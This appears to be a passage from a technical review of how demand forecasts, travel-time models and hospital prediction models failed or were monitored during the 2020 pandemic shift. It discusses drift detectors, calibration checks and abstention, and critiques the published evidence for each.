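A load forecast is usually a single number with no measure of confidence. Some models also give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual load a stated share of the time, such as 95%. An interval that widened in March 2020 would have been a useful warning.

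The French fixed model assumes that the noise in load has a constant variance, so a prediction interval based on that assumption would not have widened during lockdown. The model's typical error before lockdown implies a 95% interval of about ±2,100 MW. In the first month of lockdown, its typical error was 2,961 MW, and an interval of that width would have contained the actual load perhaps half the time.

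A Kalman filter calculates a new variance, P, at every step, but the formula doesn't include the size of the forecast error. In the invented example, the filter's 95% interval on the first lockdown morning is 47.2 to 52.8 GW, well above the actual load of 44 GW. The next morning's interval is narrower, at 44.6 to 49.4 GW, because the filter treats each observation as added information regardless of the error. Another load of 44 GW would fall outside it again. With a break, the first interval would have been 43.5 to 56.5 GW, which includes 44 GW, but only because a person had increased the filter's uncertainty.

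These intervals are calculated from the formulas. Obst and colleagues scored only single-number forecasts, so their study can't show how real intervals performed. Arjomandi Nezhad and colleagues (2022) tested range forecasts for Germany in *Pandemic Aware Day Ahead Demand Forecasting* and found them accurate. But their models could use data on pandemic policy, so the result is little evidence of how intervals from a model built before COVID-19 would perform. Researchers could rerun forecasts for the lockdown period using *A global hourly electricity demand dataset for studying power system resiliency*, which matches hourly load in 35 countries with a daily index of lockdown strictness.

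For forecasts more than a week ahead, Britain's electricity control centre extended the most recent week's load into the future, assuming that restrictions would stay the same. It found that decisions improved when its staff also gave the highest and lowest loads they thought possible, as Ben Young of the control centre explains in npower Business Solutions' *Managing energy demand over lockdown*.

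## Grocery, retail and travel-time forecasts

In March 2020, the North American grocery-delivery company Instacart often predicted wrongly that shops had items such as toilet paper, so customers ordered things they didn't get. The share of items that its workers found in shops fell from 93% to 61%. Later, Instacart and Google switched their models to more recent data, while the meal-delivery company DoorDash got better forecasts by using data going back a full year.

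### Instacart's model of what is on the shelf

Customers use Instacart's app to order from local shops, and workers called shoppers collect the items. Instacart's availability model estimates the probability that a shopper will find a given product in a given shop. Its inputs include the time, the day of the week and details of the product, according to VentureBeat. If the probability is low, the app can hide the product or suggest choosing a replacement in advance. Shoppers mark each item as "found" or "not found", so Instacart usually learns the outcome within hours or days of the order.

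Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the fall from 93% to 61% began in mid-March, and that Instacart's engineers learned from it that the model needed retraining. The first reported sign of the problem was therefore a measured outcome, which the company saw in real time. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* describes a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found at the beginning of March. The two accounts probably describe the same fall. Mid-March fits better with the first US stay-at-home orders, which Instacart also links to the shortages.

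Vanian calls the figure a measure of the model's accuracy, but it appears to be the share of ordered items that shoppers found. When shelves emptied, that share would fall if customers kept ordering scarce items, even if the model had correctly given those items low probabilities. A fairer test would compare the share found with the average probability the model gave to the same items. If that average was still about 0.93 when shoppers were finding 61%, the model was badly overconfident. Neither Vanian nor Instacart reports the probabilities, so the size of the model's error is unknown. Vanian notes that the model may have worked well on its old training data but poorly in practice, so a test on stored data could have wrongly suggested that the model was still accurate.

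Instacart cut the data its model used from 30 days to a week, and sometimes to three days. (Vanian reports a cut from several weeks to at most ten days.) Instacart also began running the model every hour instead of every two or three hours, and doubled the number of products it covered. Shops could now submit their purchase limits, and the app hid products that were probably out of stock, so customers searching for baking yeast in early April might not have seen any.

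By June 9 the measure was back to about 85%, so Instacart had regained 24 of the 32 lost points in just under three months. Some of this recovery probably came from shops restocking and panic buying easing, rather than from the model. Hiding products also raises the measure without getting customers more items. Suppose customers order 100 items and shoppers find 61. If the app had hidden 20 of those items, including five that were on the shelf, shoppers would have found 56 of the remaining 80. The measure would have risen to 70%, but customers would have received five fewer items.

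Hiding products also deprives the model of labels, because nobody orders them and so no shopper reports that they are back in stock. In a later post, Instacart says its models adapt slowly to abrupt changes because they need many observations. It also describes a trade-off between showing more products and finding more of the ones customers order. The company can now adjust the cut-off for showing a product by retailer, location and product type without retraining the model.

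### Choosing a training window

A training window is the period of past data that a model learns from. The simplest case is a moving average, which forecasts next week's sales as the average of the last *k* weeks:

forecast = (total sales in the last *k* weeks) / *k*

In an invented example, a shop sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week. Demand rises to 300 in one week, stays there for four weeks, and then returns to 100. The table shows each week's forecast from three windows.

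| Week | Actual sales | 1-week average | 4-week average | 8-week average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 125 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| 4 | 300 | 300 | 250 | 175 |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 250 | 200 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

No averaging window predicts the surge in week 1. After that, the one-week average is wrong only in week 5, when demand drops back. The eight-week average is too low throughout the surge, and its forecast for week 9 is still twice the actual demand.

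When demand is stable, the longer window is better. If weekly sales vary randomly around 100 packs with a standard deviation of 20, the typical error of a forecast that averages the last *k* weeks is 20 × √(1 + 1/*k*), which is 28 packs for one week and 21 for eight. The difference is larger for products that few people buy. Suppose an item is in stock 80% of the time and shoppers look for it four times a week. A week of their reports gives an estimate with a standard error of 20 percentage points, and 30 days of reports would about halve that. A short window also contains no earlier Christmas or summer, so the model can't learn how those seasons affect demand.

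The example assumes that the shop can sell everything people want, which makes short windows look more accurate. If the shop had only 150 packs in week 1, it would record sales of 150, and the one-week average would forecast 150 for week 2, when people wanted 300.

Many grocers chose to forecast from just the past week or two of data. Matt Schwartz, the head of Afresh Technologies, which sells ordering software to grocers, called this "a cruder process" but said it gave a better idea of coming demand, according to ReFED's *Forecasting*. The risk is that a brief surge is projected forward as if it would last. At the travel company Airbnb, a large event pushed up bookings in one market for a quarter, the team refitted its model early, and the next two forecasts were too high, according to Katz's *How we knew COVID was over*.

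A model can also use several time windows at once. Instacart later rebuilt its availability model in three parts. The first estimates how often shoppers normally find a product, using the most local and recent data that give a large enough sample. For bananas, that might be the last seven days at one shop, and for a rarely bought product, the last 180 days across the whole country. The second estimates how far availability over the past half day to 30 days has departed from that norm. The third uses the latest report from the shelf, but only for the roughly 1% of items that have one from the last ten hours.

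### Why DoorDash used more old data

DoorDash forecasts demand for every half hour in each region, to work out how many drivers it needs. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, explains that the model aims for a chosen percentile of demand instead of the average. If it aimed for the 60th percentile, for example, its forecast should be above actual demand about 60% of the time. DoorDash checks this every day, giving more weight to busy places and times:

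share over-forecast = (orders where the forecast was too high) / (all orders)

This is a calibration check, and the actual outcomes are known very soon after the predictions. When restaurants closed their dining rooms, the model began severely underestimating demand, which lowers this share. Cai charts the share over time but doesn't report whether it alerted anyone to the problem, or whether late deliveries or complaints did so first.

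The model partly recovered by itself, and the team then tried to improve it. They had trained the old version on eight weeks of data. Using less pre-pandemic data made no difference or made the forecasts worse, while training on the whole past year improved them significantly. In a three-week test, the new model's daily share stayed within DoorDash's target range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old one. This improvement can't be attributed entirely to the longer training period, because the team had also changed the model's settings and added better inputs, such as the day of the week and the time from the nearest meal.

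Training on a year of data did not slow this model's response to changes in demand, because its inputs include demand from a few days earlier. A moving average over a year would respond slowly. The model uses those inputs for the current level of demand and the training data for how demand usually changes from that level. The French electricity model similarly used the previous day's load. However, a model of this kind trained during a surge can learn that demand always keeps growing. Cai found signs of this, but removing the past-demand inputs made the forecasts worse.

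Refitting a model on new data may not be enough if its structure is wrong. Airbnb's forecasts for small markets used information from other markets that had behaved similarly before 2020, but those markets recovered from the pandemic at different speeds. Katz reports that refitting on recent data left errors at about three times their earlier level. The team then changed which markets the model used, and the errors fell by a little over half. At bol.com, a Dutch online retailer, the data scientist Eryk Lewinson recalls in *Navigating chaotic times* that his team began with quick fixes and eventually restored the accuracy of its forecasts with an input designed for COVID-19.

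### Online shops and automatic ordering

The best-known account of retail models failing is Heaven (2020), *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models*, published in MIT Technology Review in May 2020. The article describes how toilet paper, face masks and hand sanitiser quickly replaced phone cases, phone chargers and Lego among Amazon's ten most common searches. The change happened first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States.

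These search rankings come from Nozzle, a London consultancy that advises Amazon sellers on advertising. They are good evidence that the inputs to retail models changed quickly, but they don't measure any model's error.

The article gives less evidence of actual failures. It describes problems at three companies, all based on accounts from Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy. One company supplied sauces and condiments to shops in India, and bulk orders disrupted its automatic inventory system. Another was a streaming service with a faulty recommendation system. The third sold investment advice based on the mood of the news, and Sharma predicted that its advice would be skewed but didn't report a measured error. The article doesn't name the companies, give error rates or report whether the sauce supplier first noticed stock-outs, complaints or forecast errors.

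Pactera Edge said automation was "in tailspin". Others told Heaven that their systems were just about coping, with people correcting them by hand when necessary. Featurespace said it had adjusted its fraud models. Phrasee, which generates marketing text, said it had banned phrases such as "going viral" and "stock up" because it expected them to upset people. Its staff already checked everything its system produced.

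Heaven also reports a claim by Rael Cline, Nozzle's chief executive, that Amazon had begun to favour sellers who handled their own deliveries, to take pressure off its warehouses. Cline inferred this from outside Amazon. He also said that a product's promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked on an advertisement would buy it. If so, advertising models that ignored delivery times lacked an input that had become much more important.

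Gizmodo reports that Amazon ran short of toilet paper and bottled water in March and that its one- and two-day deliveries took several days longer. These were the first signs the public saw, but it is unclear what Amazon's staff noticed first. Household staples are normally among the easier products to forecast, and Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* uses them as its example of predictable demand. But the shortages don't show how wrong the forecasts were, because even a perfect forecast of March's demand could not have increased toilet paper production.

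A retailer could have detected the surge from its sales alone. In a study of retail data described by the McGill University publication Delve, sales in some categories doubled or tripled from around mid-March, and a statistical check for unusual sales could easily spot the jump. This analysis was done after the fact.

At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, software recommends clothes to human stylists, who decide what to send in every order. Sales of leggings and similar clothes rose 350% in one quarter, and the stylists had to anticipate what customers wanted because the algorithms had fallen behind, according to *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020). The stylists could reject a confident but outdated recommendation before it affected an order. Pressman doesn't report how Stitch Fix first learned that the recommendations were out of date.

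### Google's travel times

Google Maps estimates travel time by combining live traffic with past traffic patterns. In the company post *Google Maps 101*, Lau (2020) reports that worldwide traffic fell by up to 50% when lockdowns began. Lau also writes that Google had "recently" changed its models to prioritize patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones. Lau doesn't say when Google made the change, but the post is dated September 3, almost six months after Italy's national lockdown began.

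Past patterns matter most for the later part of a trip. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts for short stretches of road, using data from January 2020. In New York, simple forecasts from live speeds alone had a typical error of 42 seconds for immediate travel and 70 seconds for travel an hour later. Simple forecasts from past speeds, averaged over 17 weeks, had errors of 48 and 52 seconds. Google's new model combined both kinds of data and reduced the errors to 37 and 47 seconds.

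During lockdown, live data would have shown clear roads, while older traffic patterns still included a rush hour that no longer happened. Suppose afternoon traffic on a 10-mile stretch of freeway normally moves at 15 miles an hour, and lockdown raises this to 65. Three weeks later, the average speed over the past 17 weeks is about 24 miles an hour, which gives a predicted travel time of 25 minutes. A four-week average gives 11 minutes, while the actual drive takes nine. A model that also used live speeds would have made a smaller error, especially for roads the driver was about to reach.

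There is no public record of how large Google's errors were in spring 2020. Lau states that predictions had been consistently accurate for over 97% of trips, but doesn't define "accurate" or give a separate figure for lockdown. *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks* (Lange and Perez, 2020), published the same day by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, repeats the 97% figure and doesn't mention the pandemic. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues tried to choose regions for their live tests where COVID-19 had changed traffic least, because they wanted to measure performance in normal conditions. Their results are therefore little guide to how the model performed when traffic was abnormal.

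It is unclear from any of the three accounts which signal led Google to change its models. The company could have measured its errors within minutes, as soon as drivers finished their trips. Complaints would probably have been a weak signal, since few people complain about arriving early on unexpectedly empty roads.

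## Drift detectors tested on hospital data from 2020

A drift detector needs no outcomes, so in principle a hospital could have run one every day in spring 2020. Researchers in Canada, England and Germany later ran detectors on stored hospital records to see what they would have shown. The studies were all retrospective, so no hospital acted on the alarms, and stored records are often cleaner than live data. Most of the studies found clear signs of the pandemic, but staff could already see the change. The alarms were also an unreliable sign of whether a model had become less accurate.

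### How a drift detector works

A drift detector compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the rule as:

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

P_ref is the distribution of the data in a reference window, such as the year before the pandemic. P_cur is the distribution in a recent window, such as the past two weeks. δ measures the distance between them, and ε is the threshold for an alarm.

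Comparing raw data works badly when each case contains thousands of values, as an X-ray does. Most detectors therefore reduce each case to a short list of numbers. For images, these numbers can come from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. A simpler option is to use the deployed model's scores.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of reducing the data on two collections of small images, which they altered by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing some images from one category. Tests on the model's scores did best overall, detecting 47% of the shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. These tests can miss changes in the inputs that leave the distribution of scores unchanged, because many different inputs can get the same score.

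The detector then needs a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. The hospital studies mostly used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives its square as:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two cases from the reference window, y and y′ are two recent cases, and k measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. MMD measures how much more alike cases are within each window than across the two. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it equivalently as the largest difference between the two windows in the average of any function from a certain family of smooth functions. MMD can therefore detect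 changes in spread or in combinations of values, as well as changes in the average.

In the invented hospital, the share of patients the model flagged rose from 10% to 30%. Suppose a detector records each patient as 1 (flagged) or 0 (not flagged), with σ = 1. Two patients with the same value then have a similarity of 1, and two with different values have a similarity of 0.37:

MMD² = 0.886 + 0.735 − 2 × 0.785 = 0.051

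When the model outputs only ones and zeros, MMD² is proportional to the squared change in the alert rate, so this detector adds no information to a chart of that rate. MMD is more useful when the model has many outputs.

To test whether 0.051 is large, the software pools the patients from both windows, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates MMD². It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD² of at least 0.051. A typical detector raises an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05.

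### Chest X-rays in Mississauga

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken from January 2016 to December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The model checked each X-ray for 14 conditions, including pneumonia. The drift detector combined the model's 14 outputs with a 512-number code for each image, then compared images from different periods using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Each test on the pandemic data compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. When too few patients came in, the researchers lengthened the period.

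The model's AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave. The detector signalled a shift when COVID-19 arrived and another when the first wave ended, both with a delay. Some delay is unavoidable because the 30-day window has to fill with the new kind of image. Radiologists didn't need the alarm because, according to Kore and colleagues, the unusual lung patterns and the drop in other patients were both obvious to them.

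The alarm at the end of the wave probably occurred because the reference window moved over time. By then it contained first-wave images, so a return to ordinary patients looked like a shift. A detector with a moving reference also stops signalling if a change lasts, because the reference and current windows eventually both contain the change. With a fixed reference, the detector would keep signalling, but it would also pick up every slow change in the hospital's patients since the reference period.

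The pandemic was a large enough change to detect with 500 images, but milder changes took far more data. In an artificial test, the researchers replaced part of the recent sample with images of men only. With 500 images in each window, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once 40% of the sample had been replaced. If half the patients were men to begin with, that would raise their share to 70%. Trillium's dataset averages about 130 usable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 would take a month, and a small hospital might need most of a year.

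The detector was also more sensitive to some patient groups than others. It detected a change when patients aged 18 to 35 made up an extra 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to make up an extra 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. The detector was more sensitive to extra inpatients, the most common type of patient, than to extra outpatients, which contradicted their first suspicion that rare groups are easier to detect. A hospital using such a detector would probably be late to detect a change among its oldest patients, who were most at risk from COVID-19.

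Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking a model's accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. But a hospital mainly cares about drift that causes errors, and the study doesn't show that this drift caused any. The AUROC is an average over 14 conditions, none of which is COVID-19. The model may have been as good as before at finding pneumonia. Alternatively, the average may have hidden a decline in some conditions, or the labels may have been wrong, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports.

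Their better argument is that drift can invalidate a hospital's accuracy checks. In their example, a hospital checks the model each month on a fixed number of men and a fixed number of women, in proportion to its usual patients. If women suddenly make up most of its patients and the model is less accurate for them, the monthly result stays the same while the real error rate rises. A drift alarm would alert the hospital that it needs a new sample.

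### Seven hospitals around Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), the drift detector's results depended on the length of the recent window. The study covers 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals from January 2010 to August 2020. Two of the hospitals belong to Trillium, and several of the researchers also worked on the X-ray study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. The detector used MMD to compare the model's scores, the combination that had performed best in trials with artificial shifts.

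When the researchers compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data, the detector found no shift. When they used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, it found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The pooled test probably missed this shift because patients from quieter months diluted April's. Dilution had a similar effect in Rabanser and colleagues' image experiments. With 1,000 images, their score-based test detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image, but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten.

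Short windows produce more false alarms because the detector tests the data every day. The replay ran for 550 days, from March 2019 to August 2020. With a threshold of 0.05, a detector would be expected to signal on about 27 of those days even if nothing changed. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.01 for deciding when to update the model, which reduces the expected number of false alarms to five or six.

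The events that were most dramatic for staff were not always the ones the detector found. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for blood clots. The pooled test detected both changes, although it had missed the pandemic. AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower after the shift. When two hospitals replaced their test for heart damage with a more sensitive version, however, the detector did not detect the change.

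Subasri and colleagues also used the detector's alarms to decide when to retrain the model. This worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the reported gain in AUROC over the unchanged model, 0.44, is probably a mistake. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, and nothing else in the paper suggests that it performed so badly.

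The researchers also seem to have tuned the updating rules on the same 18 months they used to test them, which a hospital in March 2020 could not have done. Retraining needs outcomes even when detection does not, and partly to allow for delays in obtaining them, their best version used the previous 60 days of data. A model updated in early April 2020 would therefore have been trained mostly on patients admitted before the first wave.

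### When the accuracy measures disagree

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict at triage whether an emergency patient at Southampton General Hospital in England would be admitted. They used 40,309 visits for training, then tested the model on 37,367 later visits from before the lockdown of March 23, 2020, and on 4,726 from then until the end of April. The hospital had the outcomes, but they were still hard to interpret.

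AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, a fairly small drop but too large to be chance. In March, the weekly drops were not statistically significant, even though far fewer people were walking in and a larger share of patients needed admission. A hospital checking AUROC weekly would have had little reason to act in the first weeks.

Average precision (roughly, the positive predictive value averaged over all possible thresholds) rose instead, because a larger share of the patients who came were admitted. As with the sepsis alerts, a more common outcome can raise positive predictive value even while a model gets worse. With the threshold set to catch 75% of admissions, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of the patients who were discharged.

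The researchers proposed watching the model's reasons as well as its results. They used SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much each one raised or lowered it. To make weeks comparable, they converted the values for each visit into shares:

share of input i = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₙ|)

φᵢ is the SHAP value of input i. If arriving by ambulance adds 0.10 to a patient's predicted risk, age adds 0.06 and breathing rate adds 0.04, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%.

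The average share for breathing rate jumped in March 2020, before AUROC had clearly fallen. The share for how patients arrived also rose and stayed high. The share for the patient's main complaint dropped because staff were recording vague categories such as "unwell adult". The hospital later added a "COVID-19" category, which a model trained before the pandemic would have treated as missing information.

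Duckworth and colleagues suggest that such changes could prompt retraining before a model gets worse, but the evidence for this is thin. They looked at the data before picking out the inputs whose shares had changed most, and they set no threshold for an alarm. The share for breathing rate had also peaked in December 2019, probably because of flu, when the model was working normally, so a hospital that retrained in response would have done so unnecessarily. SHAP values also depend only on the inputs and the model, so they can't show a change in how the inputs relate to the patient's outcome.

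For surgical patients in Munich, the measures disagreed in the opposite way. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (2023) used records from a university hospital to predict death after surgery. The table shows how a model trained on pre-pandemic data performed.

| | Before the pandemic | April–May 2020 | June–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.951 | 0.914 | 0.931 |
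| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.144 | 0.074 | 0.150 |
| True positive rate | 72% | 77% | 67% |
| Survivors wrongly flagged | 7.3% | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 8.6% | 6.7% | 8.5% |

The area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, halved in the first wave, while AUROC stayed above 0.9. Only about 1% of patients died, so a small increase in the share of survivors flagged produces many false alarms. Among the 2,251 patients in the first wave, the model wrongly flagged about 236 survivors, compared with the 163 it would have flagged at the old rate.

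Only 22 of those patients died, so a few deaths among patients who happened to have low scores could account for much of the drop in the halved figure. At the study's threshold, the rise in false alarms was the only statistically significant change.

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models on the hospital's records from 2014 to 2019. The average area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 in early 2020 to 0.07 in the first wave, and average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87. The first-wave test appears to use the same 2,251 patients and 22 deaths as the earlier study, so it may be weaker confirmation than the number of models suggests. The statistical tests compare models with each other, and chance variation in one small group of patients could lower the scores of all 269.

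They also checked the inputs one at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the first wave, they found significant changes in many inputs, including age and a blood marker of inflammation, while the death rate stayed near 1%. They found no significant change in the main inputs for the period January to March 2020.

The test's finding of no change before the first wave is hard to trust. Anaesthetists rate how ill each patient is, and the share of patients in the third of five categories had already risen from 20% to 25% by January to March 2020. In the first wave it was 26%. The test reported no change for the rise to 25% but a highly significant change for the rise to 26%, although the earlier sample was twice the size.

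The Munich researchers tried to protect the models in advance by giving older records less weight, training on only the last six months of 2019, and rescaling the inputs, but none of these measures prevented a drop in performance.

Retraining on first-wave data may have made predictions worse. In the earlier Munich study, the retrained model had an AUROC of 0.907 for June to September 2020, compared with 0.931 for the old model. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.052, compared with 0.150 for the old model. The study concludes that hospitals should avoid retraining too early and should run the old and new models side by side for a while. Running both is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence for the advice, because first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data and the two models also had different settings. The confidence interval for the new model's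 true positive rate is also wide, from 19% to 75%, which is about what a test on 13 deaths would give.

### False alarms and silence

Monitoring can raise an alarm about a harmless change or miss a harmful one. Ordinary drift detectors are especially prone to false alarms because they react to any change in the data. *When to Trust a PFN* examines four datasets, including records of diabetes patients and loans, where a natural shift had only slightly reduced the model's accuracy. Five standard detectors, including MMD, all separated the new data from the old well, with an AUROC of at least 0.9, but a team that retrained after each alarm would have gained little.

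Rabanser and colleagues' detector gave a false alarm, in this sense, on a standard collection of handwritten digits. It reported a shift between the official training and test sets, which researchers generally treat as interchangeable. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but the model still classified them well.

Data from a hospital in Western Australia show both failures over several years. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a triage model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017. They then simulated its use on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, checking it every quarter. The sum of patients' predicted probabilities of admission forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day.

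They monitored each input with the population stability index, which sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A population stability index (PSI) above 0.25 counts as a large shift. The invented hospital's rise from 10% to 30% gives a PSI of 0.20 × ln(3) + (−0.20) × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.27.

The drift score for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters, so the alarm was on almost continuously. It was on even in 2018, when the old model still performed about as well as retrained ones. The alarm could not have been used to identify when the model's performance declined, which was mostly between 2020 and 2022. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave.

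AUROC erred in the other direction, as the averages show.

| | 2016–2017 data | 2018–2023, unchanged model | 2018–2023, retrained every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| Average daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 |

The unchanged model's average AUROC was higher than at the start, but its bed forecasts became much worse. Its expected calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, roughly quadrupled. An error of 7.4 beds is around 12% of the roughly 60 patients the hospital admitted each day. A typical daily miss could not be as small as 0.04 beds, so high and low forecasts must cancel out in this measure, and the errors on individual days were probably larger than 7.4 beds.

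Retraining roughly halved the bed error but didn't stop it from growing. Williams and colleagues added new data to all the old data each time, so recent changes had little effect on the model. Retraining every quarter was no better than retraining every six months. For this hospital, comparing each day's forecast with that day's admissions would have worked better as a monitor than AUROC or PSI, without needing a statistical test.

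### Testing for harm without outcomes

Researchers have recently tried to build detectors that respond only to shifts that make a model less accurate. One approach is to check whether several models that fit the old data equally well disagree on new cases. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong, possibly the deployed model.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a monitor called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. D3M draws many slightly different versions of the deployed model, measures how often each gives a different answer from the original, and keeps the highest rate. It does this for many samples of familiar cases, then raises an alarm if the highest rate on new cases is above, say, 90% of those recorded on familiar ones.

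The researchers tested D3M on hospital records, using a model trained on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. When they ran the model on later half-years, its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms, unlike some of the standard detectors. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with growing numbers of patients from other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and the standard detectors all detected the change. The paper doesn't name the dataset or analyse the pandemic separately, so these results are weak evidence of how D3M would have performed in April 2020.

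D3M's detection rate also varied widely between runs when samples were small. With 50 patients from an unfamiliar hospital, it detected a harmful shift in heart-disease data 69% of the time on average, compared with 27% for a version of MMD. Like every monitor that uses only inputs, D3M can miss pure concept drift, because all versions of the model can give the same wrong answer.

Another approach estimates the model's errors directly. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to predict the first one's errors and raises an alarm when the predicted errors increase. This method should ignore many harmless changes, but the second model is also trained on old cases, so a pandemic could make both models wrong at the same time. The same paper criticises methods of this kind for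 stopping at detection without specifying what an organisation should do after an alarm.

It helps to know whether the patients changed or the data feed broke. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply the observed changes to old cases with known outcomes and measure how the model performs on them. They reproduce the population change and the data faults separately, to estimate both current performance and how much fixing the faults would help. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved both estimates. Researchers could have tested the Penn cancer model this way by deleting blood results from 2019 records and counting how many dying patients dropped off the list. The test would still have assumed that patients without blood tests in 2020 were like the patients whose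 results the researchers had deleted.

If some outcomes are available, a hospital can test for harm itself. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a model's running error and raises an alarm only when it rises too far above its normal level, with a limit on the probability of a false alarm. Dolin and colleagues propose two separate tests. The hospital first checks whether the data have changed. If they have, it collects outcomes and tests whether performance has dropped by more than an amount τ that it chose in advance:

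M_before − M_now > τ

M can be accuracy or any other performance measure. This makes good use of a detector that is easy to run but oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to some checking instead of an unnecessary retraining. But the second test never runs if the first one fails to raise an alarm, as the pooled test did in Toronto.

Checking whether a shift is harmful need not take long. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell new images from old ones and labelled only the images it rated most likely to be new. Labelling 0.1% to 1% of the images was enough to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. In Mississauga, 1% of a month's X-rays would be about 40 images, which a radiologist could review in an afternoon. If the model got 80% of them right, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. Because the sample would contain only the most unusual images,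 it could reveal a serious failure on a new disease but not the model's overall accuracy.

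## Models that can decline to predict

Even a correct alarm from a drift detector doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. Abstention is a more precise safeguard, because the model checks each case and declines to predict when the case looks unfamiliar or the prediction is uncertain. In 2020 it would probably have sent a person some of the cases that models got wrong, especially those with missing data. It would have missed many others, because they looked enough like old cases for a model to score them confidently. There is little direct evidence. The original study of COMPOSER, a sepsis model built to abstain, used data that ended in February 2020, just before the first wave, and the model entered clinical use only in December 2022.

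### Low confidence is a weak filter after a shift

The simplest kind of abstention has the model decline to predict when its own confidence is low, as in confidence-based routing. Researchers had reason to doubt this approach before the pandemic. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and online advertising records that differed increasingly from the training data. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over to shifted data.

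One of the methods was temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. Developers choose the constant using familiar data. On the advertising records, which are closest to the tables that banks and shops use, temperature scaling made the probabilities worse once the data had shifted. Ensembles, which average several separately trained models, did best on most measures. *Trust Issues*, a 2020 paper on medical tables, also reached a negative conclusion about using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar patients.

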